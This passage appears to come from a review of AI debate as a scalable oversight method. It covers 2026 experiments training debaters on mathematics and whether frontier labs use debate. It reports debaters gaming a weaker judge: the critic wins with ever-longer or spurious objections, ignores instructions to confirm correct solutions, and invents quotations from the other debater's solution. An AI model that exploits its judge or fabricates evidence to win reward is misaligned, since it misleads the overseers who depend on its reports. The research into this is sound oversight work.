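Bob's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the hope that both debaters become honest. In preliminary runs he wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge found convincing, and he soon won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit him to between 50 and 150 words, which also keeps him from properly explaining a subtle error. They think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome if nothing restrains the players.

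Even with a limit, he pursued the reward instead of following his instructions. One prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, and instead quibbled over the wording of the problems. When the judge was deliberately weakened, he invented quotations from Alice's solution.

So training produced more accurate answers without making both debaters honest. If the system stops debating after training and only answers questions, accuracy may be what matters. But that accuracy depended on a rough balance between Alice's tricks and Bob's, which a stronger model might upset.

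To check for the cycles of forgetting that Irving and colleagues had feared, the researchers matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Bob improved over roughly the first 25% of training and Alice over roughly the first 40%. After that, neither showed consistent progress, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. They compared only neighbouring versions, though, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

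In another test, the researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured. He made slow progress, but he learned well when they rewarded him just for saying whether Alice was right. Bob could often tell that an answer was wrong, then, but had trouble convincing the judge. In the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe, by contrast, the debater can't locate the error.

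The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training soon taught her to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test, and it is much milder than exploration hacking.

Two other projects from 2026 had similarly mixed results. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells, Velja and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their model could already solve most of the problems, so they limited how long it could think. The answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

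Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* approximated training with less computation by having each debater write several statements and keep the most successful one. Adding a critic made the answers more accurate, but making the critic better at winning brought little further improvement.

All three projects measured the accuracy of the system's answers on problems with known solutions. Debate is meant for tasks without known solutions, where a plausible falsehood may be much harder for a judge to recognise than a mistake in a calculation.

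### Whether laboratories use debate

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all done research on debate. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes training debaters by self-play, together with a judge, on questions whose answers the researchers knew. The judge considered the whole exchange and didn't have to focus on a single disputed claim. The researchers expected this to make debates less brittle, but also expected that some questions would take enormous resources to settle and others would perhaps be impossible to settle.

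No frontier laboratory has publicly documented using debate to train or supervise the models it releases. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say the same of scalable oversight protocols in general, but only in passing, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a paper about whether researchers understand the code that AI systems write for them. A laboratory could be using debate without having said so. The Google DeepMind experiment trained a Gemini model, but for research. Arcadia Alignment expects laboratories to become more likely to train with methods like debate as tasks become too difficult to supervise directly.
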